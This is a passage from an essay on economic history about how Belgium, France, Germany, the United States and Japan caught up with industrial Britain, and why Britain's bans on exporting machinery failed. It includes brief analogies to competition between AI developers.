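| Metals | 5% | 45% |
| Mining | 5% | 70% |
| Other manufacturing, apart from food | 23% | 16% |

France was strong in industries that depended on skill and design, such as fine silk, and weak in those that depended on coal. This was a sensible use of its resources, but counting coke furnaces doesn't show that.

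Even so, France was much poorer than Britain. Harley cites estimates that put French income per person in 1830 at barely two-thirds of the British level, and real wages in Paris at between half and three-quarters of those in London. He attributes much of the difference to farming. British farmers mostly rented their land and hired labour, so the more productive ones could expand. French peasants had secure customary rights to their land, which made it harder for productive farmers to take over from less productive ones.

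People also left French farms slowly. Tilly's figures show that farming and other primary work still employed 41 per cent of French workers in 1911, down from 52 per cent in 1856. Industry's share rose only from 27 to 30 per cent.

"Backward" therefore describes French farming better than French manufacturing. France grew richer without copying everything Britain did, but this left Britain far ahead in the industries France had not copied. In 1860 Britain made about 60 per cent of Europe's pig iron, and France made 14 per cent.

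## How Germany and the United States overtook Britain

Belgium and France moved closer to Britain without passing it. The United States had passed it on most measures by the First World War, and historians still argue about whether Germany had too. A first AI developer that loses ground could likewise keep a smaller lead or lose it entirely.

### When each country passed Britain

The overtaking dates in the table vary by more than a century. The German figures for output per worker come from *Openness And Britain's Productivity Performance, 1870-1990* (Broadberry, 2001), and the American ones from *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom* (Broadberry and Irwin, 2004). The steel dates come from *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021). The dates for total output are rough estimates from population and output per person.

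| Measure | United States passed Britain | Germany passed Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1870s | By 1913 |
| Steel output | By the early 1890s | By the early 1890s |
| Output per worker in manufacturing | Before 1840 | Level or ahead by 1907 (disputed) |
| Output per worker in the whole economy | 1890s | 1960s |
| GDP per person | 1900s | Not before 1914 |
| Industrial output per person (Bairoch) | About 1910 | Not before 1914 |

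Larger populations explain the early dates in the first row. Around 1910 the United States had about 92 million people, Germany 65 million and Britain 45 million. Germany could therefore match Britain's total output even though the average German produced only about three-quarters as much as the average Briton.

Steel is the most commonly cited evidence of British decline. American output rose from a fifth of Britain's in 1871 to 4.6 times as much in 1912, and just before the First World War Germany made more steel than Britain, France and Russia together. But Ding points out that these figures combine two different products. Germany mostly made cheap steel by the Thomas process, a British invention of the 1870s, and sold a lot of it abroad at dumping prices. Britain had moved towards open-hearth steel, which was better and more expensive, and in 1890 it made about four times as much of it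 as Germany. British firms even bought German steel, improved it and re-exported it.

### Why American factories led long before the American economy

In 1840 an American factory worker already produced 2.4 times as much as a British one. But output per worker across the whole economy was 6 per cent lower in the United States, mainly because farming employed 60 per cent of American workers in 1849 and only 28 per cent of British ones in 1851.

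Broadberry and Irwin give American output per worker in 1849 as $168 in agriculture, $410 in industry and $500 in services, for an average of about $286. If the United States had divided its workers among the three sectors as Britain did, with the same output per worker in each, the average would have been $369, which is 29 per cent higher and enough to put the country ahead of Britain. The calculation is too generous, because a farmer who moved to a factory town would not necessarily have produced as much as the workers already there. Still, it shows how a country could have the world's most productive factories and yet produce less per worker overall, because more of its people farmed.

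Americans moved out of farming over the next sixty years, and by 1909 only 30 per cent of them worked in it. The next table shows how output per worker changed in each sector, with Britain set at 100 in every year.

| | United States, 1870 | United States, 1910 | Germany, 1871 | Germany, 1911 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 92 | 109 | 56 | 67 |
| Industry | 145 | 187 | 86 | 122 |
| Services | 77 | 119 | 66 | 81 |
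| Whole economy | 94 | 125 | 60 | 76 |

The largest American gain was in services. Railway companies learned to handle huge volumes of traffic at low margins, and steamship lines, tramways and telephone companies adopted the same methods. American output per worker in transport and utilities rose from 88 per cent of the British level in 1870 to 191 per cent in 1910. In manufacturing, it rose only from 183 to 202 per cent.

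The United States overtook Britain later in GDP per person than in output per worker because a smaller share of Americans worked. In 1870 only 32 per cent of the American population was in the labour force, compared with 45 per cent in Britain, partly because American families had more children. Output per worker was 94 per cent of the British level, but GDP per person was only 68 per cent.

Other historians think the United States overtook Britain earlier. Marianne Ward and John Devereux date it to around the mid-nineteenth century, because they think American farmers, miners and builders were also well ahead of British ones. Frankema, Woltjer and Smits (2013), in *Changing Economic Leadership*, support them on farming and mining. They compared farm-gate and factory-gate prices from around 1910, whereas Maddison had worked backwards from 1990 prices. They conclude that the United States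 was challenging Britain long before 1900, but they also find the two economies so similar in the 1880s and 1890s that they doubt anyone can date the change to one period. In all these accounts the American factory lead is very old, which is a problem for explanations that begin in 1870.

### Where Germany led and where it trailed

Germany was a collection of separate states until 1871. Prussia, the largest, brought many of the others into a customs union in 1834, so manufacturers could sell across their borders duty-free. The first German railway opened a year later. Railways connected the new market, carried coal and ore, and gave ironworks and engineering shops a large customer at home. *Explaining Anglo-German productivity differences in services since 1870* (Broadberry, 2004) shows that by the eve of the First World War, Germany was ahead of Britain in output per worker in transport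 and communications. Broadberry credits this lead largely to the railways.

German industry also had universal banks, which each took deposits, made long-term loans and sold companies' shares. Deutsche Bank, founded in 1870, is the best-known example. Most German firms were too small to deal with such banks, so the banks can explain the growth of steel and electrical engineering better than the growth of the whole economy.

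Universities and technical colleges mattered most in chemistry. In 1890 Germany had twice as many academic chemists as Britain, and its universities produced about two-thirds of the world's chemical research. British chemists had introduced the first synthetic dye, but German firms worked out how to make such dyes profitably. By 1913 they made more than 85 per cent of the world's supply. German companies also supplied about half of the world's exports of electrical goods.

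The general productivity of German factories is harder to establish. In *Comparative Productivity in British and German Manufacturing Before World War II*, Broadberry and Burhop (2007) find that British and German workers were about equally productive from 1871 to 1938, with the Germans perhaps 5 per cent ahead in 1907. In *The Anglo-German Productivity Puzzle, 1895-1935*, Ritschl (2008) thinks the German lead was much larger.

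They disagree partly about which workers to count. The German census of 1907 included people in tiny workshops and part-time workers in farming districts, while the British census left many of them out. Removing these people from the German figures raises Germany's average output per worker.

The other part concerns how much German output grew after 1907. Historians have a good comparison for 1935, when Britain and Germany were almost level, and they estimate earlier years by working backwards. The less German output grew after 1907, the higher it must have been in 1907. An older index shows German metalworking growing by 70 per cent between 1913 and 1929. Ritschl puts the growth at about 20 per cent, because the older index inferred output from wages and ignored the bargaining power that German workers gained after the war. Working backwards with his index gives Germany a lead of around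 30 per cent in 1907. Broadberry had already objected to Ritschl's earlier estimates of a large lead, because they are hard to reconcile with how little value German industry seems to have added per worker. German factories had at least drawn level with Britain's by 1907, but the size of any lead remains unsettled.

Britain was still well ahead of Germany in output per person in 1913, although Germany had caught up in every branch of industry. Farming held down the German average, as it had in 1871. Just before the war, agriculture employed 35 per cent of German workers and 12 per cent of British ones. A tariff on foreign grain helped keep unproductive German farms in business, while Britain let in cheap American grain and British workers moved into better-paid jobs. Services added to Britain's lead, because German shops, banks and offices served a more spread-out population and London had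 the world's largest cluster of merchants, insurers and bankers.

### Did later starters grow faster?

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian, argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that the later a country industrialized, the faster its industry grew once it started. A late starter could borrow the newest machines without repeating the decades of trial and error behind them. It would also build larger plants and concentrate on heavy industry. It would lack some things Britain had built up slowly, such as a class of rich merchants ready to invest, but other institutions could take their place. He thought the big banks did this in Germany, and the state did it in Russia, which was further behind.

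As a rough test, the next table uses Bairoch's index to estimate when each country reached a level of 25, Britain's level in 1830, and how long it then took to double its industrial output per person.

| Country | Reached 25 | Years from 25 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1830 | 19 |
| Belgium | 1854 | 37 |
| United States | 1865 | 23 |
| France | 1872 | 35 |
| Germany | 1880 | 19 |

The last column does not fall steadily from top to bottom, as it would if Gerschenkron were right. Germany, the last to start, only matched Britain's speed. Belgium and France took much longer than Britain, even though they could copy what Britain had worked out.

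Gerschenkron's claim fits better over a longer period. Germany went from 25 to 85 on the index in 33 years and the United States in 39, while Britain had needed 48, mostly because British growth slowed in the second half. But Belgium took 58 years, and France had reached only 59 on the index by 1913. Gerschenkron was also thinking of total industrial output, which grows faster than output per person when the population is rising. Even so, in this small group, when a country started is a poor guide to how fast it grew. Coal, farming and the size of the market seem to have mattered at least as much.

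### American resources and machines

American mills began with British designs, some of which the emigrant Samuel Slater had memorized, but American manufacturers soon developed their own methods. Land was plentiful, so people could earn a decent living by farming, and factory owners had to pay well to attract them. The economic historian John Habakkuk argued in 1962 that these high wages gave owners a strong reason to replace workers with machines.

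The economist Alexander Field found that American manufacturers did not use more capital overall than British ones. But much of that capital was in buildings, so American factories could still have had more machinery. Broadberry and Irwin think the important difference was in how firms worked. American firms relied heavily on machines, fuel and raw materials to make standard goods, while British firms employed skilled craftsmen, who were easier to find in Britain, to make goods to order. Both methods improved, so the American lead in output per worker stayed large without growing much.

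American firms also sold to a large home market whose customers accepted standard goods. Foreign trade earned only 8 per cent of American national income in 1913, compared with 26 per cent of Britain's. In the late 1880s and early 1890s, miners opened vast iron-ore fields near Lake Superior. The ore made American iron and steel goods cheaper and helped turn the country into a net exporter of manufactures.

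The best-known American method was interchangeable manufacture. Craftsmen had traditionally made guns and clocks by filing each part until it fitted its neighbours. American firms instead used a series of machine tools, powered machines that cut and shape metal, and set each one up for a single operation. The parts were so nearly identical that workers could assemble them with little or no filing. Armouries and clockmakers developed the system early in the century, and makers of sewing machines, reapers, bicycles and cars took it up later.

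British engineers who toured American factories in the 1850s were impressed that the Americans used machinery "in almost every department of industry", though they thought the machinery itself was no better than their own. By 1907 American industry used more than twice as much mechanical power per hour of work as British industry and 2.8 times as much as German industry.

### New industries, or new methods in every industry

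Political scientists have usually explained changes in economic leadership by *leading sectors*, the new industries that grow fastest after a big invention. The country that dominates such an industry earns monopoly profits until other countries learn to copy it. On this account, Britain rose by dominating cotton, and Germany and the United States overtook it by dominating steel, chemicals and electrical goods.

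Ding argues that countries gain more from a *general-purpose technology*, such as steam power or electricity, which has many uses across the economy. No country keeps such a technology to itself, so the country that gains most is the one that spreads it through the most industries. This takes decades because each industry has to redesign its work and train its people. The two theories make different predictions about the years from 1870 to 1914.

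| | Leading sectors | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|---|
| When most growth comes | Soon after the invention | Decades later |
| Where the advantage comes from | Inventing first and dominating sales | Adopting widely |
| Which industries improve | A few new ones | A broad range |
| What a country needs most | Top scientists and research laboratories | Many ordinary engineers |

He finds that most of the famous inventions arrived too late to have put the United States ahead. Electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and a quarter in 1909, and did not pass half until about 1919. The country had only 8,000 cars in 1900 and only seven makers of synthetic dyes in 1914. Machine tools fit the timing better, because inventors had made the main breakthroughs by the 1860s and one industry after another adopted the tools from about 1880.

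The United States did not dominate invention either. British machine tools were better than American ones throughout the period, and German ones were more sophisticated in some fields. The United States, Germany, Britain and France all built their first central power stations between 1882 and 1884. The Americans then built far more, and by 1900 they had ten times as much electric tramway as any other country.

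Productivity also rose across many industries. In nearly 60 per cent of the American industries in one study, output per hour grew by between 1 and 3 per cent a year from 1899 to 1909. Industries based on the great new inventions, including electricity, chemicals and the combustion engine, accounted for 29 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity over that decade. Most of the growth came from other industries, as Ding says, though 29 per cent is a large share for a few young industries.

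He attributes the American success to engineers. The Morrill Act of 1862 used federal land to support colleges that taught practical subjects, and the number of engineering schools rose from 6 that year to 126 in 1917. In 1906 the United States had about ten times as many engineering students as Britain, or roughly five times as many per person. Engineering societies helped firms agree on standard screws and other parts. In Stanford HAI's 2022 interview *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, he adds that Germany trained plenty of mechanical engineers but taught them too much theory and too little about industry.

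Ding makes a good case that dyes and electricity did not put the United States ahead before 1914, but his own explanation, which relies on new engineering schools, fits the dates poorly. Broadberry and Irwin find that American factory workers were already more than twice as productive as British ones in 1840, decades before the Morrill Act, and that the ratio was slightly lower in 1910. The schools can't have created the lead, though they may have helped maintain it while the share of Americans working in manufacturing doubled, from 11 per cent in 1849 to 22 per cent in 1909.

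Germany and the United States also overtook Britain largely because of services and the movement of workers out of farming. Machine tools contributed to both, since they were used to make locomotives for the railways and the reapers that replaced farm workers. But it is hard to credit mechanical engineers with better railway management or cheap land. Ding acknowledges that the industries using machine tools were only part of manufacturing, which produced less than a quarter of American national income.

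Supporters of a rival theory credit giant companies and their mass production. He replies that mass-production firms accounted for only 10 to 20 per cent of manufacturing's contribution to productivity growth. That weakens the rival theory, but it also limits how much he can claim for interchangeable manufacture, whose best-known result was mass production. His case therefore depends on the many smaller firms that used machine tools to make goods in batches or to order.

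A final difficulty is that the choice of winner depends on the measure used. Ding picks the United States because it passed Britain in output per worker and Germany did not. Someone more interested in industrial or military strength might pick Germany, where chemicals and steel look more important. The case therefore tests his theory against only one meaning of economic power.

In the interview, Ding applied the theory to AI. The main advances in deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, came in the 2010s. If AI spreads as earlier general-purpose technologies did, he said, it might take four decades to show up in national productivity. He advised governments to train a wide pool of engineers and to help ordinary firms use the best laboratories' inventions. The forecast depends on people having to do the slow work of redesigning each industry. Kokotajlo and Davidson expect AI to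 do much of that work, which could make the delay far shorter.

### Did British businessmen fail?

Britain's industrial growth slowed after 1880, just as its rivals' growth accelerated. Many historians have blamed British businessmen, who supposedly clung to old methods and left the new industries to foreigners.

Electricity is the best example for those who fault Britain for falling behind. The British engineer Charles Parsons built the first practical steam turbine in 1884, which later made electric power much cheaper. Yet in 1892 Britain's electrical engineers passed a resolution complaining of the country's "backward condition" in using electricity.

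In 1970 the economist Deirdre McCloskey answered the charge that British businessmen were incompetent. If they were, she argued, they should have got less out of their workers and capital than the Americans did. Broadberry's later figures support her for the economy as a whole. American total factor productivity was 95 per cent of the British level in 1870 and about 90 per cent in 1910. Americans produced more per worker by then because each worker had more capital. In industry alone, the Americans were about 50 per cent ahead in total factor productivity, but they had been just as far ahead in 1870.

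Other critics blame the bankers of the City of London, who sent a large part of the nation's savings abroad and, the critics say, left British factories short of money. Broadberry replies that finance was itself highly productive, and that British manufacturing kept pace with the rest of Europe in output per worker. His second point does not fully answer the critics, because a shortage of capital could have kept manufacturing small without making it inefficient. But in 1913 Britain had a larger share of its workers in manufacturing than any other country, so it is hard to argue that the sector was unusually small.

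Tariffs may have hurt Britain somewhat. In 1903 British exporters faced an average duty of 73 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent in Germany, while Britain let most foreign goods in duty-free. British exporters turned increasingly to the Empire, which took 26 per cent of their exports in 1870 and 37 per cent in 1913. Free trade benefited Britain by moving workers out of farming early, but this meant that Britain had already made most of this gain by 1870, when its rivals still had theirs to come.

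### Faster followers or a new race

Some of the catch-up came from Britain's slowdown, and Bairoch's index gives a rough idea of how much. Between 1880 and 1913, the ratio of Britain's index to Germany's fell from 3.5 to 1.35. If Britain had kept up its 1860 to 1880 growth rate of about 1.5 per cent a year, its index would have reached 144 in 1913 instead of 115, and the ratio would have fallen to 1.7. In proportional terms, about three-quarters of Germany's catch-up would still have happened. The same share of the United States' catch-up would have happened too, but its index of 126 would have left it behind Britain in 1913.

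If Britain had kept growing as fast as it did from 1830 to 1860, Germany and the United States would have managed only about a fifth of the catch-up they actually achieved. Few historians would expect an economy to grow that fast for eighty years, but the comparison matters for AI because some people expect the leader to keep accelerating.

New technologies could also have helped Germany and the United States by making Britain's experience with the old ones less valuable. Britain certainly had less of a head start in the new ones. Belgian ironmasters began using coke more than a century after the British, while the four main industrial countries built their first power stations within three years of one another. Germany never had to overcome a long British lead in dyes or electrical goods.

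But these industries were still small when the United States passed Britain in output per worker during the 1890s. Almost all American factories then ran on steam or water power. Germany had a much stronger position in dyes but did not pass Britain on that measure until the 1960s. Before 1914, the new industries mostly gave Britain's rivals an advantage they would use later.

Steel is a partial exception, because it was already a huge industry and its technology had changed completely since 1850. But Britain had the new methods first, since British inventors developed both the Bessemer and the Thomas processes. Within about forty years of Bessemer's invention, Germany and the United States were each making more steel with these methods than Britain was.

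## How Japan industrialized from further behind

Japan started much poorer than Belgium, France, Germany or the United States and, unlike them, was neither a neighbour of Britain nor a former British colony. In 1874 income per person in Britain was 3.3 times the Japanese level, whereas in 1870 it was about 1.7 times the French or German level. Few Japanese people could read a European language, and Western powers had forced Japan to sign treaties that limited its control over its own trade.

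Japan's later success shows that a country can catch up from far behind, but not that it is likely to. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein observe in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (2025) that today's high-income countries are English-speaking, close to England or rich in natural resources, except for Japan and its former colonies. How long Japan took also depends on what counts as catching up. It defeated Russia in 1905, but its average income did not come close to Britain's until about 1970.

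Japan may not have started out quite as poor as historians used to think. Maddison put its GDP per person in 1874 at $756 in 1990 prices. *How did Japan catch-up with the West?* (Broadberry, Fukao and Settsu, 2025) raises this to $1,013, because newer data show slower growth between 1874 and 1955, which implies a higher starting point. On the paper's figures, the average Japanese person in 1870 was about as well off as the average Russian or Portuguese.

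### From the treaties to the model factories

The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers since the 1600s, had kept most foreigners out for over two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan opened some ports in 1854 and agreed to trade in 1858. Under the treaties, foreigners in Japan answered only to their own consuls' courts. Japan could not raise its tariffs without foreign consent, and from 1866 most duties were about 5 per cent. France had doubled the price of British iron with a tariff in 1822, but Japan could not impose a tariff like that on its own until it regained full control of its tariffs in 1911.

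In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, rival nobles overthrew the last shogun in the name of the emperor Meiji. The new government promised in its founding oath to seek knowledge throughout the world. Japanese officials had watched Britain defeat China in the First Opium War of 1839–42 and feared Japan would be next.

The government hired about 2,400 foreigners, who stayed for an average of four years. They spent more than half of their time teaching or working for ministries that built railways, telegraphs and other public works. One purchasing agent said Japan needed instructors as well as machinery, and called such an instructor "a live machine". In 1871 the government also sent about a hundred officials and students abroad for two years on the Iwakura Mission. In the same year it founded an engineering college, run by a young Scot, Henry Dyer. Students there learned in English from British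 manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies.

Japan paid for much of this with a new land tax. From 1873, landowners paid a fixed percentage of their land's value instead of a share of the harvest. By 1884, Japan was raising eight times as much tax per person as China, where reformers were also trying to import Western technology.

British engineers built Japan's first railway, from Tokyo to Yokohama, with a loan raised in London. It opened in 1872. Japan did not build its own locomotive until 1893, whereas Belgium had built one within months of opening its first line.

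The government also set up model factories. At Tomioka, a French manager taught young women to reel silk on French machines from 1872. *The Role of Cotton Spinning Books* (Tamagawa, 2002) reports that in the same year the government bought a private cotton mill with 2,000 English spindles to spread the technique. Many state enterprises lost money, and in 1880 the government decided to sell most of them. Mitsubishi took over the Nagasaki shipyard in the 1880s, and Mitsui bought Tomioka in 1893. The buyers got factories with trained workers, often at low prices.

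### Making British machines pay

Japan's first cotton mill opened in 1867, but the industry did badly for another sixteen years. The United Nations University describes early mills with unreliable power and machines so badly installed that they shook and spoiled the yarn. The mills needed foreign engineers but couldn't afford them. Most had only about 2,000 spindles, too few to spread the cost of an engine and skilled staff.

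The Osaka Spinning Mill opened in 1883 with 10,500 spindles and a steam engine. Its machines were British, but its owners ran them for longer hours than British mills did. *Exploring Japanese History*, a series from nippon.com, describes day and night shifts that kept the mill running 24 hours a day. A machine that runs for two shifts instead of one makes about twice as much yarn a year, which roughly halves the cost of the machine per pound of yarn. This saving mattered a great deal in Japan, where machines were expensive and labour was cheap.

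Osaka's first machines were mules, which needed skilled spinners, usually men. Within ten years Japanese mills were replacing them with ring frames, which twist and wind the thread in one continuous motion. Women with little training could run a ring frame, and mills paid them less. The mills also learned to blend cheap Indian cotton with better grades.

Even with ring frames, a Japanese spinner made only an eighth to a quarter as much yarn as a skilled British spinner on a mule. Japan's low wages made up for this. Broadberry and colleagues compare the two countries across all of industry. In the table, Britain's figure is 100 in every year, and wages are measured against the prices of industrial goods.

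| | Japanese wage | Output per worker | Labour cost per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 11.1 | 16.6 | 66.6 |
| 1911 | 13.4 | 20.5 | 65.2 |
| 1920 | 19.2 | 31.4 | 61.3 |

In 1911 a Japanese worker produced about a fifth as much as a British one for less than a seventh of the wage, so Japanese goods cost about a third less in labour. Japanese output per worker then rose by half in nine years, but wages rose almost as fast, so Japan's cost advantage hardly changed.

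Japanese mills made much better use of their machines than of their workers. Juhász and colleagues cite Gregory Clark's finding that by 1910 Japanese mills got 96 to 98 per cent as much output from each unit of capital as British mills did. Chinese mills also had cheap labour but reached only 66 to 79 per cent, so low wages alone cannot explain Japan's result.

Large orders for a few standard products helped Japan industrialize. Choi, in *Meiji Cotton Spinners' Growth Strategy*, quotes a visitor who thought Osaka owed its advantage over Manchester more to mass production than to cheap labour. The factory he had seen was weaving only six types of cloth.

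Historians also disagree about how the good methods spread. In 1974 Gary Saxonhouse gave most of the credit to the spinners' trade association, which collected technical information and passed it to its members. Braguinsky and Hounshell (2014), in *Spinning Tales About Japanese Cotton Spinning*, used more detailed records of individual firms and found large differences in their productivity and profits. They think Saxonhouse understated how hard it was to copy the good methods. Competition drove the weaker mills out of business, and better-run firms took over their machines and workers.

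Steel took longer. The government opened the Yawata steelworks in 1901, funded partly by the indemnity China paid after losing a war to Japan in 1895. A German company designed the works, but the first blast furnace ran badly on Japanese coke and shut down in 1902. It did not run properly until 1904, after the Japanese engineer Noro Kageyoshi had altered it. The ironworks at Le Creusot had similar trouble in the 1780s, when it used British methods with French materials. Japan was still importing most of its steel when the First World War began.

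### Did translated books make the difference?

In 1883, 25 years after the trade treaties, raw materials and other primary products still made up about 80 per cent of Japan's exports. By 1896 manufactured goods made up about 60 per cent. Juhász and colleagues argue that the change came so late and so suddenly because people in Japan had to wait until they could read, in Japanese, how to make things.

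A search of library catalogues for technical books in 33 languages found that, in 1870, 84 per cent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. There were 71 in Arabic. Japan's national library holds 706 technical books in Japanese from before 1880 and 2,823 from before 1890. The second figure is higher than the 1870 total for any European language except English and French.

Translators first had to invent Japanese words for technical terms. For "telegraph", Fukuzawa Yukichi combined the Chinese characters for "electric" and "message" into *denshin*, which any educated Japanese reader could remember. Everyone also had to use the same words, so the government produced English–Japanese dictionaries in 1862 and 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000. Private publishers had little reason to pay for technical translations because rivals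 could paraphrase them. Of the translators Juhász and colleagues could identify, 74 per cent worked for the government.

Japan's first cotton mill shows how slow adopting foreign technology was without dictionaries. Its technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, read Dutch but not English, so he waited a year for a Dutch translation of an English book on spinning. The mill opened eleven years after he was hired.

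To test their idea, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could learn from the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. They collected 460 English technical books covering the main traded industries, along with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They turned each set of texts into a list of numbers, one for each word or pair of words, with more weight on words that were frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. If *P* is the list for the patents and *Mᵢ* the list for the manuals of industry *i*, the industry's score is

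$$\text{BPR}_i = \frac{P \cdot M_i}{\lVert P \rVert \, \lVert M_i \rVert}$$

This score, called British Patent Relevance, is 0 if the two texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored highest, at 0.146, and lead lowest, at 0.007. Because the books are in English, the score doesn't depend on what Japanese translators chose to translate.

They then compared the scores with export growth between the early 1880s and the late 1900s, using trade records for 37 countries and colonies. The table shows how much faster exports grew each year in an industry whose score was one standard deviation higher. The middle row is the sum of two of their estimates.

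| Exporter | Difference in annual growth |
|---|---|
| Japan | +12.1 percentage points |
| Countries and colonies speaking English, French, German or Italian | +0.8 points |
| All others | −7.0 points |

Japan's industries grew faster where British technology had more to offer them, while in places without technical books such industries grew more slowly. Between 1875 and 1880, Japanese exports also grew more slowly in these industries, as they did elsewhere in Asia. A clear positive relationship appears only when the period extends to 1895 or later. The result for Japan holds when textiles or exports to Asia are left out, and when later British patents or American ones are used.

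The evidence is weaker for the countries that already had plenty of technical books. Juhász and colleagues describe the effect there as positive but smaller than in Japan, and suggest that Japan had more to learn, which is plausible. The effect in these countries, 0.8 points, is close to zero, though clearly higher than in places without the books. The scores also explain only about 11 per cent of the variation in growth between Japanese industries.

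Juhász and colleagues argue that most Meiji reforms came too early to explain a change in the 1880s, but other possible causes date from that decade. Japan founded its central bank in 1882 and returned to a silver-backed currency a few years later. The state also sold factories, and the Osaka mill opened. Growing industries may also have increased the demand for books. Fixing the scores in advance deals with this problem when comparing industries, but not when explaining why the total number of books rose when it did.

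Juhász and colleagues claim only that access to technical knowledge was necessary, not that it was sufficient. China's holdings of technical books grew from about 1,000 in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but the country did not begin a long period of fast growth until after 1976. Japan's success alone can't prove that translation was necessary, but it does show how much work may be needed to use a technology well after obtaining it, which was one of the doubts about stolen AI code.

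### When Japan caught up

Japan reached three different goals over more than seventy years.

| Goal | Date | Years after 1868 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported more cotton yarn than it imported | 1897 | 29 |
| Defeated a European great power | 1905 | 37 |
| Reached 90 per cent of British income per person | 1970 | 102 |

By 1897 Japanese mills were competing successfully with Indian ones in Asian markets. But this was only one industry, and in 1913 Japan still had just 2.5 per cent of world manufactured exports, compared with Britain's 31.8 per cent.

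Japan went to war with Russia in February 1904 over Korea and Manchuria. In May 1905 its navy destroyed a Russian fleet that had sailed from the Baltic to the Tsushima Strait, between Korea and Japan. The two countries made peace in September.

Japan began the war with six battleships, all built in British yards, including the flagship *Mikasa*. Of the eight armoured cruisers in the Japanese line at Tsushima, four came from Britain, two from Italy, and one each from Germany and France. Japan supplied the crews, the commanders and the dockyards that maintained the ships, and it made its own army rifles. The first battleship built in Japan, the *Satsuma*, did not enter service until 1910, and it contained many British parts.

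Russia was a much easier opponent than Britain would have been. On Bairoch's index, Russian industrial output per person in 1900 was 15, against 100 for Britain. Russia had about three times Japan's population, but it was fighting at the far end of a single-track railway and had a revolution at home. Japan's army was close to exhaustion, and its government had borrowed heavily in London and New York. The Russo-Japanese War therefore shows that Japan could match a poor European great power in East Asia.

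Most of the Japanese economy was still far behind. In 1909 income per person was 32.5 per cent of the British level, barely higher than in 1874. The figures from Broadberry and colleagues imply that the average Japanese person was then about as well off as the average Briton in 1721. Incomes grew so slowly before industrialization that a small error in the figures could move that date by decades, but the lag was clearly well over a century.

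Farming accounts for much of the delay. It employed 62 per cent of Japanese workers in 1890 and still 42 per cent in 1955. Income per person reached 45 per cent of the British level in 1940, then fell to 35 per cent by 1955 because of the Second World War. Over the next eighteen years, output per worker in mining and manufacturing grew by 9.4 per cent a year. By 1970 Japan was only five or six years behind Britain in income per person, and by 1990 it was ahead.

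Japan could win a naval war 65 years before its average income approached Britain's because winning the war required much less change. Japan needed a few thousand trained sailors and enough tax money or credit to buy six battleships, whereas raising the average income meant changing how tens of millions of people worked. A follower can therefore become a serious military rival while its economy as a whole is still far behind.

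Buying weapons left Japan dependent on its suppliers. Britain was willing to sell, and from 1902 it was also Japan's ally. But in 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than *Mikasa*, had far more heavy guns, and made every older battleship out of date. Japan went back to a British yard for the battlecruiser *Kongō*, which Vickers delivered in 1913, and then built three more ships of the same design at home.

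## Why Britain could not keep its technology at home

Britain tried for almost 150 years to keep its technology at home. In the early 1780s, it was a crime to ship a spinning machine out of Britain or to persuade a British spinner to take a job abroad. By the early 1880s, the Osaka Spinning Mill could order its machines from Britain openly. Kokotajlo thinks Britain failed because a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project would. He may be right, but Britain also failed because many people there wanted to sell the technology, and the owners of an AI company may want to do the same.

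### What the law banned

Parliament banned the export of the stocking frame, a knitting machine, in 1696 and extended the ban to other trades over the next century. The table summarizes the main Acts, and *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists most of them.

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1696 | Banned the export of stocking frames |
| 1718 | Made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad |
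| 1750 | Banned the export of tools for wool and silk |
| 1774–82 | Extended the ban to cotton and linen, including the new machines |
| 1785–86 | Added metalworking, glass, pottery, paper and leather |
| 1799 | Made it a crime to entice coal miners abroad |
| 1824 | Let skilled workers leave |
| 1825 | Kept many machines under a customs ban, with licences for some |
| 1843 | Ended the ban on machinery |

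Economists sometimes date the end of both bans to 1843, but skilled workers had been free to leave for nineteen years by then.

The penalties were heavy. Under an Irish Act of 1785, anyone who enticed a textile worker abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in prison. Anyone who exported tools for making linen, wool or silk faced a £200 fine and lost the tools.

The Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, decided which machines could be licensed for export. William Huskisson, who ran it in the 1820s, allowed heavy machines that contained a lot of raw material but tried to hold back recent and ingenious ones. In practice, officials seem to have judged machines by size. The MP James Emerson Tennent said in a debate in February 1841 that he understood a machine could pass if its driving screw was an inch and a half across (*Exportation of Machinery*, in Hansard, the official report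 of Parliament).

Britain did not let foreigners buy its spinning machines, but it did let them buy the equipment for making them. Steam engines and most tools could be exported without a licence, and "tools" included the huge machines for planing and turning metal that engineers used to build other machines. Tennent believed that the word also covered a machine that made wire brushes for combing cotton. It cut, bent and set 300 wires a minute, and one boy could look after two or three of these machines.

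### Why the ban on machines failed

Jeremy concludes from the Board of Trade's records that the bans became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. Deane, a customs official, told Parliament in 1824 that people were evading the law in countless ways, and he held the same view in 1841. According to Hansard's report of the 1843 debate on repeal, smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. If customs officers seized a few pieces, nobody else had any use for them, so the owners could buy them back for almost nothing and then export them. Other exporters lied about their cargo. One man boasted that he had exported 500 cutters for trimming woollen cloth by declaring them as chaff cutters, which farmers use to chop straw.

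By 1841 smugglers charged regular prices. Machine makers said smuggling added 40 to 50 per cent to the price of a bulky machine, 10 to 25 per cent to that of a small one, and about 25 per cent to that of the machinery for a whole cotton mill. They wanted Parliament to repeal the ban, so they had reason to make it look ineffective. But Charles Hindley, an MP who opposed repeal, also said that foreigners paid 25 per cent more, so the ban had become roughly equivalent to a 25 per cent tax on machines, paid to smugglers.

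Hindley thought the government could still enforce the ban on exporting machinery. He argued that workmen and their neighbours always knew when a machine was for export, so Parliament could make every manufacturer register the machines he built. William Gladstone, who introduced the repeal bill in 1843 as President of the Board of Trade, answered such proposals by saying that checking every parcel would need an enormous customs service, at a cost the country would never accept.

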